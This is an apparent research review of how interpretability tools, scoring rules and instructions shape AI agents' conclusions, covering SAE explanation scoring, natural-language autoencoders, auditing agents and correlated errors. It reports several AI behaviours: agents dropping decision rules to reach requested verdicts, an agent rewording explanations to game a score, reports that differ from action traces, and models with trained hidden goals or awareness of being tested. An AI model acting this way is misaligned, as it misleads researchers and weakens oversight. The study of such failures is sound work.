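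No statistic met the audit's criterion in any of the 60 combinations. The criterion was a *p*-value below 0.0025 on a standard *t*-test, plus agreement from the Wilcoxon test, which makes weaker assumptions about the data. All the effects were smaller than 0.23 standard deviations. As a control, Engmann and colleagues ranked the experts by the weight the router gave them at that exact token. That ranking predicted damage in the last layer of one model, OLMoE, with an effect of 0.231 and a *p*-value of 0.0013. They take this as evidence that the method could have found an effect of that size elsewhere.

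Removing low-ranked experts works in practice because, in some layers, removing almost any choice of experts would look harmless. In five of OLMoE's early and middle layers, removing seven of the eight active experts raised the average loss by at most 0.083 nats (the unit of prediction error), compared with 0.431 in the last layer. A developer could therefore remove an expert that a pruning tool labeled "unimportant" and see the model perform as before, even if the label were useless for choosing which expert to remove.

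The audit also has its own verdict rule, and a borderline result can pass or fail depending on which cutoff the rule applies to the Wilcoxon test. In the last layer of Qwen1.5-MoE, the variability of an expert's activations had an effect of 0.222, with *p*-values of 0.002 on the *t*-test and 0.036 on the Wilcoxon test. Engmann and colleagues call this noise because of the Wilcoxon result. The OLMoE control, which they call a signal, had a Wilcoxon *p*-value of 0.019 and a corrected cutoff of 0.01. Both results fail if the Wilcoxon test has to meet the corrected cutoff, and both pass if 0.05 is enough.

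The 60 effects also don't look quite like pure noise. Engmann and colleagues describe the signs as inconsistent, but 44 of the effects are positive, including 14 of the 15 for the size of an expert's activations. The combinations share models and text, so they aren't independent, but a weak real effect seems at least as plausible as none. The audit's stated conclusion, that no statistic had a reliably positive effect on individual tokens, is more modest and holds up better. The result covers removing one expert at a time in models with a lot of redundancy, whereas real pruning removes many experts at once and then retrains the model.

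*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026), which studied the same OLMoE model, had more encouraging results. It labeled what each expert does automatically, and acknowledges that a label can be accurate even if the expert has no causal effect. A follow-up test took ten random experts from each of three layers and used only their labels to write new prompts, each with a word the expert should promote. The expert was usually the largest contributor to that word, or at least among the top eight. On prompts written for other experts, the router did not select it 80% of the time.

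The labels clearly carry some information about when the router uses an expert. The evidence that they describe an expert's effect on the output is weaker, because OLMoE activates only eight experts per layer, so any active expert that pushes the output towards the target word at all is bound to be in the top eight. The test also calculated contributions from ordinary runs without removing any experts, so "causal" somewhat overstates the result.

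### When the score is the problem

SAE features usually get their names from an automated process that both generates and scores explanations. Delphi, a widely used library from the research group EleutherAI, shows a language model text that activates a feature and asks for an explanation. It then scores the explanation by how well a model can use it to predict which sentences ("detection") or which highlighted tokens ("fuzzing") activate the feature.

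Parkhamchuk and Payne inspected Delphi's explanations for the first 50 features of an SAE trained on the small model Gemma-2-2B, and judged that 19 of them (38%) failed. Seven were too broad or too narrow. Another seven described the input when the feature was about what the model would write next. Three were unclear or long-winded, including one that used 89 words where a person used 14, and two were simply wrong. With only 50 features, sampling error alone means the failure rate for this SAE could be anywhere from about 26% to 52%, and other SAEs could well differ.

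They then built an agent that could test hypotheses and steer the model, and asked human interpretability experts to explain the same features with similar tools. The table gives the average scores for the 27 features that all three explained. The third score uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, to compare explanations with text.

| Explanations by | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
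|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

The experts had the best score for just one feature. The simplest interpretation is that they were worse at explaining features, since an explanation should help someone predict when a feature activates, and theirs helped less. One expert explanation, about grammatical words in nonstandard uses, scored 30.5% on detection, below chance. People are also slow, and may settle on an interesting theory after looking at too few examples.

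Parkhamchuk and Payne favour the other reading, that the score is flawed. For one feature, Delphi's explanation, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection. The expert's fuller explanation, which noted that the feature also responds to "thus far" and "to date", scored 59%. For another, the expert recognised that the feature predicts a next word related to applications, but this explanation scored 55%, while Delphi's description of the input scored 85.5%. The scorer was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model for its time, and it seems to have applied explanations that included qualifications poorly.

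The "so far" example suggests that the experts weren't just worse, and the flawed score seems to explain much of the result. But the evidence that the experts' explanations were better isn't independent, because the experts wrote them to satisfy five criteria set by Parkhamchuk and Payne, who then judged them better by those criteria. A stronger scoring model, or judges who hadn't seen the criteria, could test whether the explanations were worse or the score was flawed. Some features may also be too varied to describe well in a single sentence. For the five whose activity was spread over the widest variety of tokens, even the best explanation averaged only 76.7%.

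The score also changed how the agent worked. In one run it reworded an explanation 45 times for a gain of 2%, without investigating the feature further. It rarely used its steering tool, which could have revealed features that are about the model's next word, because steering results didn't raise the score. A simple script that tried several strategies and kept the highest-scoring explanation beat both the agent and Delphi. If a tool converted these scores into PASS or FAIL, the agent would have an incentive to keep rewording until it passed, and the tool might well fail the explanation from the expert who had understood the feature.

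### Tools that return text

Some newer tools turn activations directly into words. They have no visible cutoff, and an agent can copy their output into a report as if it were an observation.

Researchers at Anthropic introduced one such tool, the natural language autoencoder. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the model they want to study. One copy receives an activation and writes a description of it. The other receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the pair for a close match:

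loss = average of ‖*a* − rebuilt *a*‖²

This formula does not require the description to be true, or even readable. The researchers therefore start with a model that can already write summaries, and they check the results by other means.

Other evidence has supported some of the descriptions. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that it had decided early on that the user was really a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found English translations of prompts paired with answers still in the original language. In another case, Claude ignored a tool's wrong answer to a sum. The descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out the answer in advance, and a separate technique for tracing the influence of SAE features supported this.

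They also tried steering. While Claude was planning to rhyme with "rabbit", they edited the description to be about a mouse, turned the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and steered with the difference. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

The descriptions also contain many false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than specific details, and that claims which recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. False claims stayed about as common throughout training. These findings all concern claims about the input text, which anyone can check by reading it. Auditors usually care about what the model was thinking, and claims about that can't be checked in the same way.

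Researchers can also use the tool to look for the belief "this is a test". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took descriptions at 50 random tokens in each transcript and counted the transcript as aware if any of them referred to an evaluation. Because one mention is enough, small error rates add up quickly. If each token independently had a one in a thousand chance of producing a false mention, about 5% of transcripts would count as aware from these errors alone. At one in a hundred, about 40% would.

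The rule flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, both of them conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers treat this 4% as an approximate noise floor, though with only 50 transcripts the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 14%. In 10 of 16 evaluations, the rule counted more than 5% of transcripts as aware, and in seven of those 10 the model never mentioned suspecting a test. The measure also rose and fell as expected when the researchers steered the model towards or away from believing it was in a test, and it tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic, which is decent evidence that it tracks something real. But they call the "any of 50" rule arbitrary and warn that a rate of 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time. An agent can reasonably use the measure to compare two sets of prompts, but not to report how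 often a model believes it is in a test.

The Jacobian lens, also from Anthropic, returns a ranked list of words. It refines the logit lens and belongs to a growing family of tools. In *the logit lens zoo*, mischief (2026) loosely defines the output of these tools as somewhat interpretable and "maybe causally relevant". *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes the method. For each layer, the researchers calculate how a tiny change in the activations would alter the model's final activations, at the same token and at later ones. They average this over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix *J*. They multiply an activation by *J* and apply the logit lens to the product, which ranks the words that the activation tends to make the model say, now or later.

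The paper's evidence includes interventions as well as readings. Swapping one intermediate concept for another could change the answer to a two-step reasoning question, even when the concept appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When researchers suppressed the representations the lens found, the model still wrote fluently but did worse at more complex reasoning. The lens can only find concepts that correspond to a single token, and the paper calls it an imperfect tool.

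In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, an outside researcher invited by Anthropic is enthusiastic about the science and finds the swapping experiments especially convincing. The reviewer expects the lens to produce "many false positives" in practice, whether from the method or from people misreading it, and thinks it is better for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them. This is an informed expectation, not a measured rate, and the reviewer would like more data. The reviewer's team reproduced the core claims on another model, Qwen 3.6 27B, but the tests on poetry and arithmetic failed, possibly because of mistakes in the replication or because Qwen is less capable.

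Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that part of the noise comes from some token positions, whose very noisy values corrupt the average. Their improved version, the J++ lens, learns to discard most of these values and filters out spurious words. In their evaluations, it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning better than the older lens did. An agent using the older lens, however, would get its word lists with no warning about the noise.

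Tools that read activations may become more important for monitoring. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and argues that such changes make it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring techniques that inspect activations directly. Low base rates also cause the most trouble in monitoring. If 1 in 1,000 transcripts contained real misbehaviour, a monitor with 80% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate would raise about 108 alarms per 10,000 transcripts, of which 8 would be real.

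## How far instructions change an agent's conclusions

A bad verdict rule does little harm if agents read the numbers and draw their own conclusions. A researcher could test whether they do by giving one agent the same numbers many times, changing only the accompanying text, and comparing the reports. Published experiments like this on interpretability tools are hard to find. The closest evidence comes from social science and programming, where researchers have changed an agent's instructions and kept the task the same.

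### Design layer and verdict layer

In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) asked two coding agents whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions, unemployment benefits and housing support. An earlier project led by the sociologist Nate Breznau had given 73 teams of human researchers this question and identical international survey data. The teams' estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

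The agents were Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, and Codex, running GPT-5.5. In each run, an agent did the whole study alone, with no memory of other runs. It wrote a plan before analysing anything, wrote and ran the code, and then had to choose between "support", "lack of support" and "not testable".

Alizadeh and colleagues divide such a study into two layers. The design layer consists of the choices that produce the estimates, such as which countries to include, how to measure immigration and which statistical model to fit. The verdict layer is the step from the estimates to a stated conclusion, and it includes rules like "supported if at least four of six estimates are negative and significant". In the steering example, the prompts, model layer and steering strength are design choices, and the 10-point cutoff for "causal" is a verdict rule.

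Variety is useful in the design layer, because a result that holds across many reasonable methods doesn't depend on any one of them. It is dangerous in the verdict layer, because an analyst with many estimates and no fixed rule can choose the conclusion after seeing them. Claude Code produced an average of 53 estimates per run, compared with 18 for Codex and 16 for a sample of 20 human teams. About 19% of Claude Code's estimates, or around ten per run, were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, and could have been used to justify a "support" verdict. Another 77%, or about forty per run, were compatible with no effect.

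Human researchers have the same problem to some degree. In Breznau's project, the share of a team's results that supported the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in the teams' conclusions.

### A stated belief and an instruction to select

Each agent did 20 runs with the ordinary prompt and 20 with each of two additions to it. One addition described the agent as a social scientist who believes that immigration strongly reduces support for social policies, and who therefore favours tougher immigration laws.

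The change in instructions had no detectable effect. The average estimate moved from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations for both agents. "Support" verdicts rose from 2 to 5 of 20 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 of 20 for Codex, which could easily be chance. But 20 runs are too few to rule out a moderate effect. A rough 95% interval for the change in Claude Code's share of "support" verdicts runs from a fall of 8 percentage points to a rise of 38.

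The 24 human teams most opposed to immigration had an average estimate of −0.013, compared with −0.001 for the 24 teams in the middle. Their prior views seem to have affected their estimates a little, but only two teams in each group concluded that the data supported the hypothesis.

The other addition was a much blunter instruction for the agent to explore "alternative analytically defensible approaches" and select the results that best fit the hypothesis.

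| | Claude Code, ordinary prompt | Claude Code, told to select | Codex, ordinary prompt | Codex, told to select |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates that were significantly negative | 18.7% | 26.0% | 23.4% | 24.7% |
| "Support" verdicts | 2 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Plans with an explicit decision rule | 11 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

The share of Claude Code's verdicts in support rose from 10% to 90%, while its estimates barely changed. The share of significantly negative estimates rose by about 7 percentage points, and some of that increase may be real, although the confidence intervals overlap. The increase is far too small to justify the change in verdicts.

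The instruction to select changed Claude Code's methods more than its estimates. The share of its models that used ordinary linear regression fell from 60% under the ordinary prompt to 22%, and the share that controlled for the type of welfare state fell from 65% to 25%. The spread of estimates stayed much the same, but Claude Code usually reached the opposite conclusion, so someone who checked only the estimates would have thought the instruction had almost no effect.

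Claude Code did roughly what the instruction asked, so it would be a stretch to call this a hidden bias. Codex mostly didn't, which needs explaining. The standard protocol included the rule "Do not tune results", and the additions seem to have come on top of that protocol, so the agents probably had two conflicting instructions. Codex may have given the protocol more weight, but the experiment can't show whether that is the reason.

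The ordinary prompt wasn't neutral either. In it, the agents read that an earlier study had found no general effect and that their goal was to test whether this null finding was robust. This framing may have contributed to some of the "lack of support" verdicts under the ordinary prompt. Alizadeh and colleagues had no condition without it, so the size of its effect is unknown.

Verdicts can also be hard to measure. The verdicts in the table come from people who read each run's conclusion. For an appendix, Alizadeh and colleagues also used automatic pattern matching, which attributed 61% of Claude Code's ordinary estimates to runs that supported the hypothesis. If only 2 of 20 runs supported it, the share could be about 20% at most, because the largest run had 107 of the 1,058 estimates. Alizadeh and colleagues warn that the automatic codes are approximations, but a researcher who monitored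 agents' conclusions this way would have been badly misled.

### What happened to the decision rules

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change in Claude Code's verdicts to "rule avoidance". When told to select, it was more likely to leave a decision rule out of its plan, but it seldom loosened a rule it had written. Under the ordinary prompt, 11 plans had an explicit rule (one passage in the paper has 12), compared with 8 under the instruction to select. Strict rules that required several outcomes to agree fell from 6 plans to 2. Among runs with no rule in the plan, at least 10 of the 12 told to select concluded "support", compared with 2 of the 9 under the ordinary prompt.

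The agent clearly loosened a standard in only three runs. In one, it adopted a new rule after seeing the results, counting 16 of 18 main estimates in the predicted direction as enough. In another, the main test was not significant, and the agent switched to a more lenient way of counting. In the third, it treated a *p*-value of 0.10 as good enough.

Missing rules can't be the whole explanation, though. Under the ordinary prompt, both "support" verdicts came from runs without a rule. None of the 11 runs with a rule concluded "support", compared with at least 6 of 8 under the instruction. If the instruction had only increased the number of plans without a rule from 9 to 12, and runs with and without rules had kept their old rates of support, about 3 runs would have concluded "support" rather than the 18 that did.

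The conclusions at the end of the runs changed more. Under the ordinary prompt, 10 of Claude Code's 20 conclusions quoted a decision rule from the plan, but under the instruction only 2 did. Writing a rule down in advance evidently gave little protection when the same agent later decided whether to apply it. A tool that computes the verdict in code would at least apply the rule, although the agent could still leave the result out of its report.

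Codex is a counterexample. None of its ordinary plans had an explicit rule, yet it concluded "support" only three times. When told to select, it more often used rules that accept either of two measures of immigration (5 runs, up from 1). Such rules are easier to pass by accident, as the earlier arithmetic showed, but its verdicts hardly changed.

It is unclear how much of this carries over to rules inside research tools. The instruction came from the prompt, where researchers normally say what they want. An agent might give less weight to text from a tool, or more if the text looks like expert guidance. The instruction was also to reach a particular answer, whereas a 10-point cutoff doesn't obviously favour either side. Finally, the data offered dozens of estimates to choose from, while an agent with a single steering result has much less choice.

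The evidence is also limited to two agents, which behaved very differently, and to one dataset and one hypothesis in social science. It does show that an agent's conclusions can change dramatically when its estimates don't. This is probably possible outside research on immigration too, but nobody seems to have measured it for interpretability agents.

### Skill files in a coding task

Skill files are closer to the text that comes with a research tool. The software engineer Dan Luu compared several in September 2026 in *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?* The agents, all Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote software for Zstd, a data compression format, from its specification. They had no internet access and could not see the tests that would grade their work. Luu varied only the advice on how to check the software, using 26 prompts, including one with no advice, and four skill files.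 Each version got 160 runs, half at medium effort and half at a higher setting. The score was the share of runs that passed every hidden test.

The prompt with no advice scored well above average and higher than the three published skill files. Luu could not distinguish the results of a joke prompt, "Make no mistakes", from those of the prompt with no advice. A five-point skill file that Luu wrote in about two minutes scored highest.

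Luu rightly warns against taking the ranking seriously. If all 30 versions had a true success rate of 50%, the highest score would still be about 58% on average. The records of what the agents did are more informative than the scores.

Agents didn't always open the skill file. Out of 160 runs, they opened the official skill for Hegel, a testing library, in 157, a popular Rust testing skill from a collection called ECC in 153, and a skill from the security company Trail of Bits in only 108. The Trail of Bits skill recommended a testing library but suggested getting approval before adding it. These agents had nobody to ask for approval, so they never added it. The advice may be sensible when a person is supervising.

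Luu concludes that the ECC skill made results worse, even though its overall score was almost as high as the score with no advice. The 7 runs that never opened the skill's file passed every test, as did 9 runs that opened it late and hardly used it. The remaining runs scored below average. Sixteen runs is a small sample, and the groups depended on the agents' own behavior, so they may have differed in other ways. A difference in effort is unlikely to explain the result, because nearly all of the 16 runs were at medium effort, where agents generally did worse.

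Agents also followed advice in form more than in substance. Test-driven development means writing a failing test before the code that should pass it. When the prompt asked for this, agents had failing tests before doing much of the programming in 67 of 160 runs, compared with none without the request. They also wrote about twice as many tests, but many were too easy, and the software was no better. With Luu's own skill, agents often identified the risky parts of the format but tested them badly. One knew that it might get the order of some data backwards, but tested this with data that was the same in both directions.

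The result closest to a research conclusion came from a prompt that asked agents to audit their finished code. They did so in 152 of 160 runs, and in 151 they reported a problem and changed something. On average, the software was about as good as it was without the audit. Some of the problems were surely real, but agents reported one in almost every audit, so a reported problem is very weak evidence about the code. An interpretability skill that tells an agent to look for causal directions could plausibly lead it to call directions "causal" so often that the label becomes similarly uninformative.

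Luu got similar results with a second task, based on the email protocol IMAP, using 40 runs for each version. Both experiments rightly kept the task fixed and changed the instructions. But the instructions covered how to work, and the outcome was whether software passed its tests. None of the skill files explained what a number meant. The test of server instructions described earlier, in which GPT-5-Mini followed a recommended procedure more often, has the same limitation. Together, the three experiments suggest that text from toolmakers can change what agents do, that agents sometimes ignore it, and that toolmakers can't safely assume it helps.

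### Access to a tool and advice on reading it

Experiments on interpretability agents have mostly varied which tools the agent has. The choice of tools can greatly change what the agent finds, but a new tool usually comes with new instructions.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models that had each received extra training (finetuning) on a narrow subject, such as false facts about baking cakes or risky financial advice. In their method, the Activation Difference Lens, they run the versions of a model from before and after finetuning on random web text, subtract one set of activations from the other, and average the difference at each of the first five tokens. They then translate these differences into words with the logit lens and a related method called Patchscope, and also use them to steer the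 model. For the cake model, the words include "Culinary", even though the web text has nothing to do with cakes.

An agent based on GPT-5 received these word lists, plus steered and unsteered answers to 20 prompts. It could send five more prompts to both versions of the model, and then it had to describe what the extra training had been about. A comparison agent got ordinary answers to the same 20 prompts and could send up to 50 more, but had no activation results. Another language model graded the descriptions from 1 to 5.

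| | Broad subject identified (grade 2 or higher) | Specific details identified (grade 4 or higher) |
|---|---|---|
| Activation results, 5 further prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Activation results, no further prompts | 82% | 24% |
| No activation results, 50 further prompts | 39% | 1% |

Minder and colleagues summarise this as more than twice as good on the broad subject and over 30 times better on details. The advantage is large however it is expressed, but the second ratio is less reliable than the first, which is solid. The 1% behind the second ratio presumably represents only one or two of 165 runs (33 models with five runs each), so one more success would have changed the ratio a lot.

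But the two agents also differed in their instructions. The system prompt told the agent with activation results to base its first hypotheses on them, test these on the models and then reconsider. It also gave guidance on how to interpret the results. The comparison agent had no activation results to interpret. The experiment therefore measures the combined value of the results and the guidance. Without this guidance, a GPT-5 agent might have understood a list headed by "Culinary", or it might have dismissed the list as noise.

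Minder and colleagues mixed unrelated web text into the extra training, which weakened the traces in the activations. When web text made up half of the mix, none of the agents averaged above grade 2. The agents probably still had the same guidance, and if so, it couldn't make up for the weaker traces. This result doesn't show how much the guidance helps when the traces are strong.

One of Anthropic's 2025 auditing agents, an investigator, could chat with a model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. Its task was to find a goal that researchers had trained the model to pursue and conceal. A single investigator succeeded in 13% of runs, and it often stuck with an early hypothesis. When Anthropic ran many investigators in parallel and had another agent pool their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

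That increase is smaller than independent investigators could produce. If each had a 13% chance of being right, and the pooling agent always recognised a correct answer, four investigators would reach about 43% and ten would reach 75%. Since there were "many" investigators, either their mistakes overlapped or the pooling agent missed some correct answers. Anthropic also used the same test while developing the agents, so the success rates may be somewhat inflated.

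The increase from 13% to 42% came from adding investigators and a step that combined their work, so it doesn't compare different advice about tool output. Anthropic also found that the interpretability tools and the training-data search were key to success, but that finding concerns access to tools. Anthropic has published the investigator's prompts, so other researchers could edit them and rerun the test.

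Access doesn't always help. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. They gave the same agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a different tool in each of 13 set-ups. The agent investigated each model 16 times per set-up and submitted ten guesses each time. With ordinary chat alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs.

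A tool that steered the model towards honesty lowered this to 22.3%. The tool returned the model's normal answer next to the steered one, so an agent that ignored the steered answers should have done about as well as with chat alone. Apparently the extra output distracted or misled the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues call the general problem a "tool-to-agent gap". A tool may bring out useful evidence when researchers test it separately, but an agent may still underuse the tool, fail to tell signal from noise, or fail to turn the evidence into a hypothesis.

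How toolmakers packaged a method also mattered. In prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the model's answer and lets the model continue, which can get the model to say things it would otherwise avoid. Prefilling by itself helped no more than chat. When the tool had a helper model write many different openings and returned all the results, success rose to 51.6%. This set-up gave the agent more evidence as well as more help, so it doesn't isolate the effect of a toolmaker's words either.

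For the SAE tool, Sheshadri and colleagues had a language model score whether the features at each token shared a theme, and the tool discarded tokens below a cutoff as likely noise before the agent saw the output. This is a sensible way to shorten a long output, but it means that a judgement about what counts as signal shaped the agent's evidence. The tool gave little benefit, and the experiment can't show whether the agent would have done better or worse with the unfiltered features.

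To measure the effect of the advice, researchers would need to give every agent the same tool and results, and change half the prompts only by removing the sentences on how to interpret those results. The Activation Difference Lens would be a convenient tool to start with because Minder and colleagues know what each of the 33 models learned. They could count how often the advice led to a correct description and how often it led to a confident wrong one. Runs in which the tool returns only noise would show whether the advice makes agents see patterns that aren't there.

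## How one wrong rule affects many runs

A bad cutoff in one researcher's own script spoils one study. In a popular tool, the same cutoff can affect every study that uses it, and the studies will tend to be wrong in the same direction. This is correlated error: an error that several runs share because it has the same cause, so that averaging does not remove it. A wrong verdict rule can spread by four routes:

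- Parallel runs call the same tool and get the same bad verdict.
- Later runs read an earlier conclusion in notes, stored memory or a public database, and build on it.
- Libraries copy a skill file from one another, so agents that run on different software follow the same rule.
- Someone pools many findings into one overall judgement, such as whether a model is safe to release, and counts them as separate pieces of evidence.

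Researchers have measured parts of this process, but mostly for wrong facts and numbers. They can still only infer how far a wrong verdict rule would spread among interpretability agents.

### Parallel runs with the same tool

Suppose 20 agents each estimate how much steering along the "this is a test" direction raises refusals. Each estimate is off by some amount, and σ² is the variance of these errors. Part of each error comes from the run itself, such as an unlucky choice of prompts. The rest comes from something all the runs share, such as a grader inside the tool that counts hesitant answers as refusals. If ρ is the shared fraction of the variance, the average of *N* runs has an error with this variance:

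σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*N*)

The runs' own errors partly cancel, so their term shrinks as *N* grows. The shared error is identical in every run, so averaging does not reduce it. With ρ = 0.5 and *N* = 20, the variance of the average is 0.525σ², the same as for 1/0.525, or about 1.9, independent runs. A thousand runs would still be equivalent to slightly less than two independent ones. With ρ = 0.1, the 20 runs would be equivalent to about 6.9 independent ones, and no number of runs would be equivalent to more than 10.

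The shared error moves all 20 estimates together, so it doesn't show up in the spread among them. With ρ = 0.5, a standard error calculated from that spread would be about 4.6 times too small.

A shared fault would matter less if agents noticed it and worked around it. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents do this, using 14 models and three tools: web search, a second model that summarised documents, and a program that ran code. They altered the tools' results before the agent saw them. For example, a search for Germany's chancellor might return a former one. In the code task, they multiplied or divided each number by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and in half the cases also reversed its sign.

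| Tool | Share of runs that repeated the false content | The same, where the model could answer correctly without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Document summaries | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code | 35.5% | 33.5% |

For each search question, Yang and colleagues planted the same false answer in every run, so the agents that believed it agreed with each other. At the average rate, about 14 of 20 agents would report the same wrong answer, and a majority vote would select it.

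In the search and code tasks, the agents warned the user in only 4.2% of the answers with false content. Two Qwen models often noticed a conflict without telling the user. They mentioned it in their reasoning in 88% and 96% of the code runs where they went on to report the wrong number, and they had often mentioned the right number there too.

Using different models helps more with some tools than others. In the code task, the rate ranged from 4.9% for Muse Glimmer to 60.4% for GPT-5.4 nano, so a mixed group of agents would often have disagreed. In web search, the lowest rate was 41.1%. On a smaller set of the search questions, four stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, still repeated the false answer about half the time.

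In the code task, six models repeated the wrong number in 40.2% of runs when it arrived as a tool result, but in only 1.8% when the user supplied the same output. This doesn't establish that agents generally trust tools more than users, because the agents had a tool only in the first condition, and the gap nearly disappeared for search and summaries.

Yang and colleagues planted wrong facts and numbers, whereas a verdict rule returns a label such as "causal". An agent may have learned in training who the chancellor is, but it can't have learned whether a newly found direction is causal. The agents in the study repeated false content more often when the facts were recent or the papers were newer than their training data, so agents may accept interpretability verdicts even more readily. But if a tool returns raw numbers with its verdict, the agent can check the verdict against them.

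Warnings had only a modest effect. When Yang and colleagues labelled search results as low-reliability and told the agents to consider the label, the average rate across six models fell from 75.4% to 70.3%. Telling agents to verify conflicting results lowered the rate in the code task from 40.2% to 30.4%, and accuracy hardly fell when the tool was working properly.

### When agreement stops being evidence

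Researchers often treat agreement among runs as confirmation. A sound rule, like the looser one in the earlier example, returns "causal" for 80% of causal directions and 10% of others. A "causal" verdict is eight times as likely for a causal direction as for any other, so each one multiplies the odds that the direction is causal by 8. Five independent "causal" verdicts would multiply those odds by 8⁵, or 32,768.

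Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the rule is broken and always returns "causal". If *n* runs all use this rule and all return "causal", they multiply the odds by:

(0.9 × 0.8ⁿ + 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1ⁿ + 0.1)

The ratio is 0.82/0.19, or about 4.3, for one run and 0.395/0.100, or about 3.9, for five runs, so five unanimous verdicts are slightly weaker evidence than one.

When every run returns the same verdict, that agreement is also evidence about the rule. If the direction isn't causal, a sound rule would return "causal" five times in a row only once in 100,000 attempts, so five such verdicts almost certainly mean that the rule is broken. Even if the direction is causal, a sound rule would miss it at least once in five runs about two-thirds of the time, so five "causal" verdicts are still a little suspicious.

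The table shows how much *n* unanimous verdicts multiply the odds under different assumptions.

| Unanimous verdicts | One shared rule, 10% chance it is broken | A separate rule for each run, each with a 10% chance | One rule, known to be sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 8 |
| 2 | 6.2 | 19 | 64 |
| 5 | 3.9 | about 1,500 | 32,768 |
| 10 | 2.0 | about 2.2 million | about 1.1 billion |

In the earlier example, 10 of 200 candidate directions were causal, so each direction starts with a 5% probability of being causal. Five unanimous verdicts from the shared rule raise that probability to only 17%, while the probability that the rule is broken rises from 10% to 87%. A researcher who multiplied the odds by 8 for each verdict would be more than 99.9% sure that the direction was causal.

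One dissenting run can make the case stronger. A rule that always returns "causal" can't produce four "causal" verdicts and one "not supported", so this result rules out that fault and multiplies the odds by about 910. If the rule returned "not supported" for a direction known to do nothing, that would also rule out the fault, and five unanimous verdicts on the real candidate would again multiply the odds by the full 32,768. But real faults are usually less extreme. A rule that is merely too lenient would sometimes return "not supported", so one dissent would be much weaker evidence against that fault.

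Adding a second agent as a critic may not solve the problem. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that automate research, argues that copies of one model share blind spots, so a debate between them can increase confidence in a wrong answer. According to the survey, panels of different models do better, but only to the extent that the models really differ. Even very different models can share a tool's mistake if they all read the same verdict from it.

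### Later runs that read earlier conclusions

Suppose an agent writes in its notes that the direction at layer 20 is causal. The next agent takes that verdict as a premise and looks for the training data that produced the direction. It may never see that the evidence was a 12-point gap, with one random direction as the control.

Some evidence can be lost before the first agent writes its notes. In some systems, a separate component summarises a tool's output for the agent, and Ding and colleagues warn that it "may smooth over an anomalous return into fluent prose". For example, a steering tool might return empty answers for 30 of 50 prompts, and the summary might describe the effect as "small but consistent". Their survey doesn't estimate how often this happens. They also note that systems seldom check whether the text the agent reasoned about matches what the tool returned.

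An agent's report may also differ from what the agent did. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) examined eight agents on 100 research tasks. It counted 484 gaps between the report and the trace (the record of the agent's actions), and 190 cascading errors. If each of the 800 runs counts at most once, about 60% had a gap and about 24% had a cascade. These figures cover research failures in general, so they don't show how many began with a tool's verdict, but they do suggest that a later agent should be wary of an earlier agent's report.

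Outsiders often cannot check the original evidence. Of the 24 working systems that Ding and colleagues examined in detail, 83% had public code, but only 38% had published the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. A second coder agreed more often on what each system had released than on some of the survey's other categories, such as how autonomous a system was.

A wrong rule can also spread through stored memory, because some agents save lessons from past tasks and retrieve them later. An agent could save "10 points means causal" after work on one model and apply it to a very different one. According to the survey, no current memory store rechecks each lesson when conditions change or separates a tested lesson from one that worked by chance. Some designs help in part. A-MEM, for instance, records the links between notes, which lets a person trace where a claim came from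 but doesn't stop a bad note from entering the store.

Repetition can also make one experiment look like several. If two later agents restate the first agent's finding without new data, a reader who counts the three reports as separate confirmations will multiply the odds by 8³, or 512, when the correct factor is at most 8. A public database such as OpenInterp's Atlas could reduce this risk by linking each claim to the original run. It could also increase the risk if other agents cite the entry and readers count each citation as a replication.

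### How a skill file spreads

A correction to Orchestra Research's SAELens skill file may not reach every copy of it. Copies have appeared in a popular collection of templates for Claude Code, in the library Skillshub, and in Hermes, an agent from Nous Research. The copies have different version numbers.

SAELens's guide to version 6 lists several removed training options. Three of them appear in version 1.0.0 of Orchestra Research's *sparse-autoencoder-training*, as the template collection distributes it: a setting for the layer, a setting for the activation function, and "ghost grads", a method for reviving dead features. The same file requires SAELens version 6 or later, so an agent that ran its training example would presumably get an error. The file's old way of loading a finished SAE still works, but it produces a warning.

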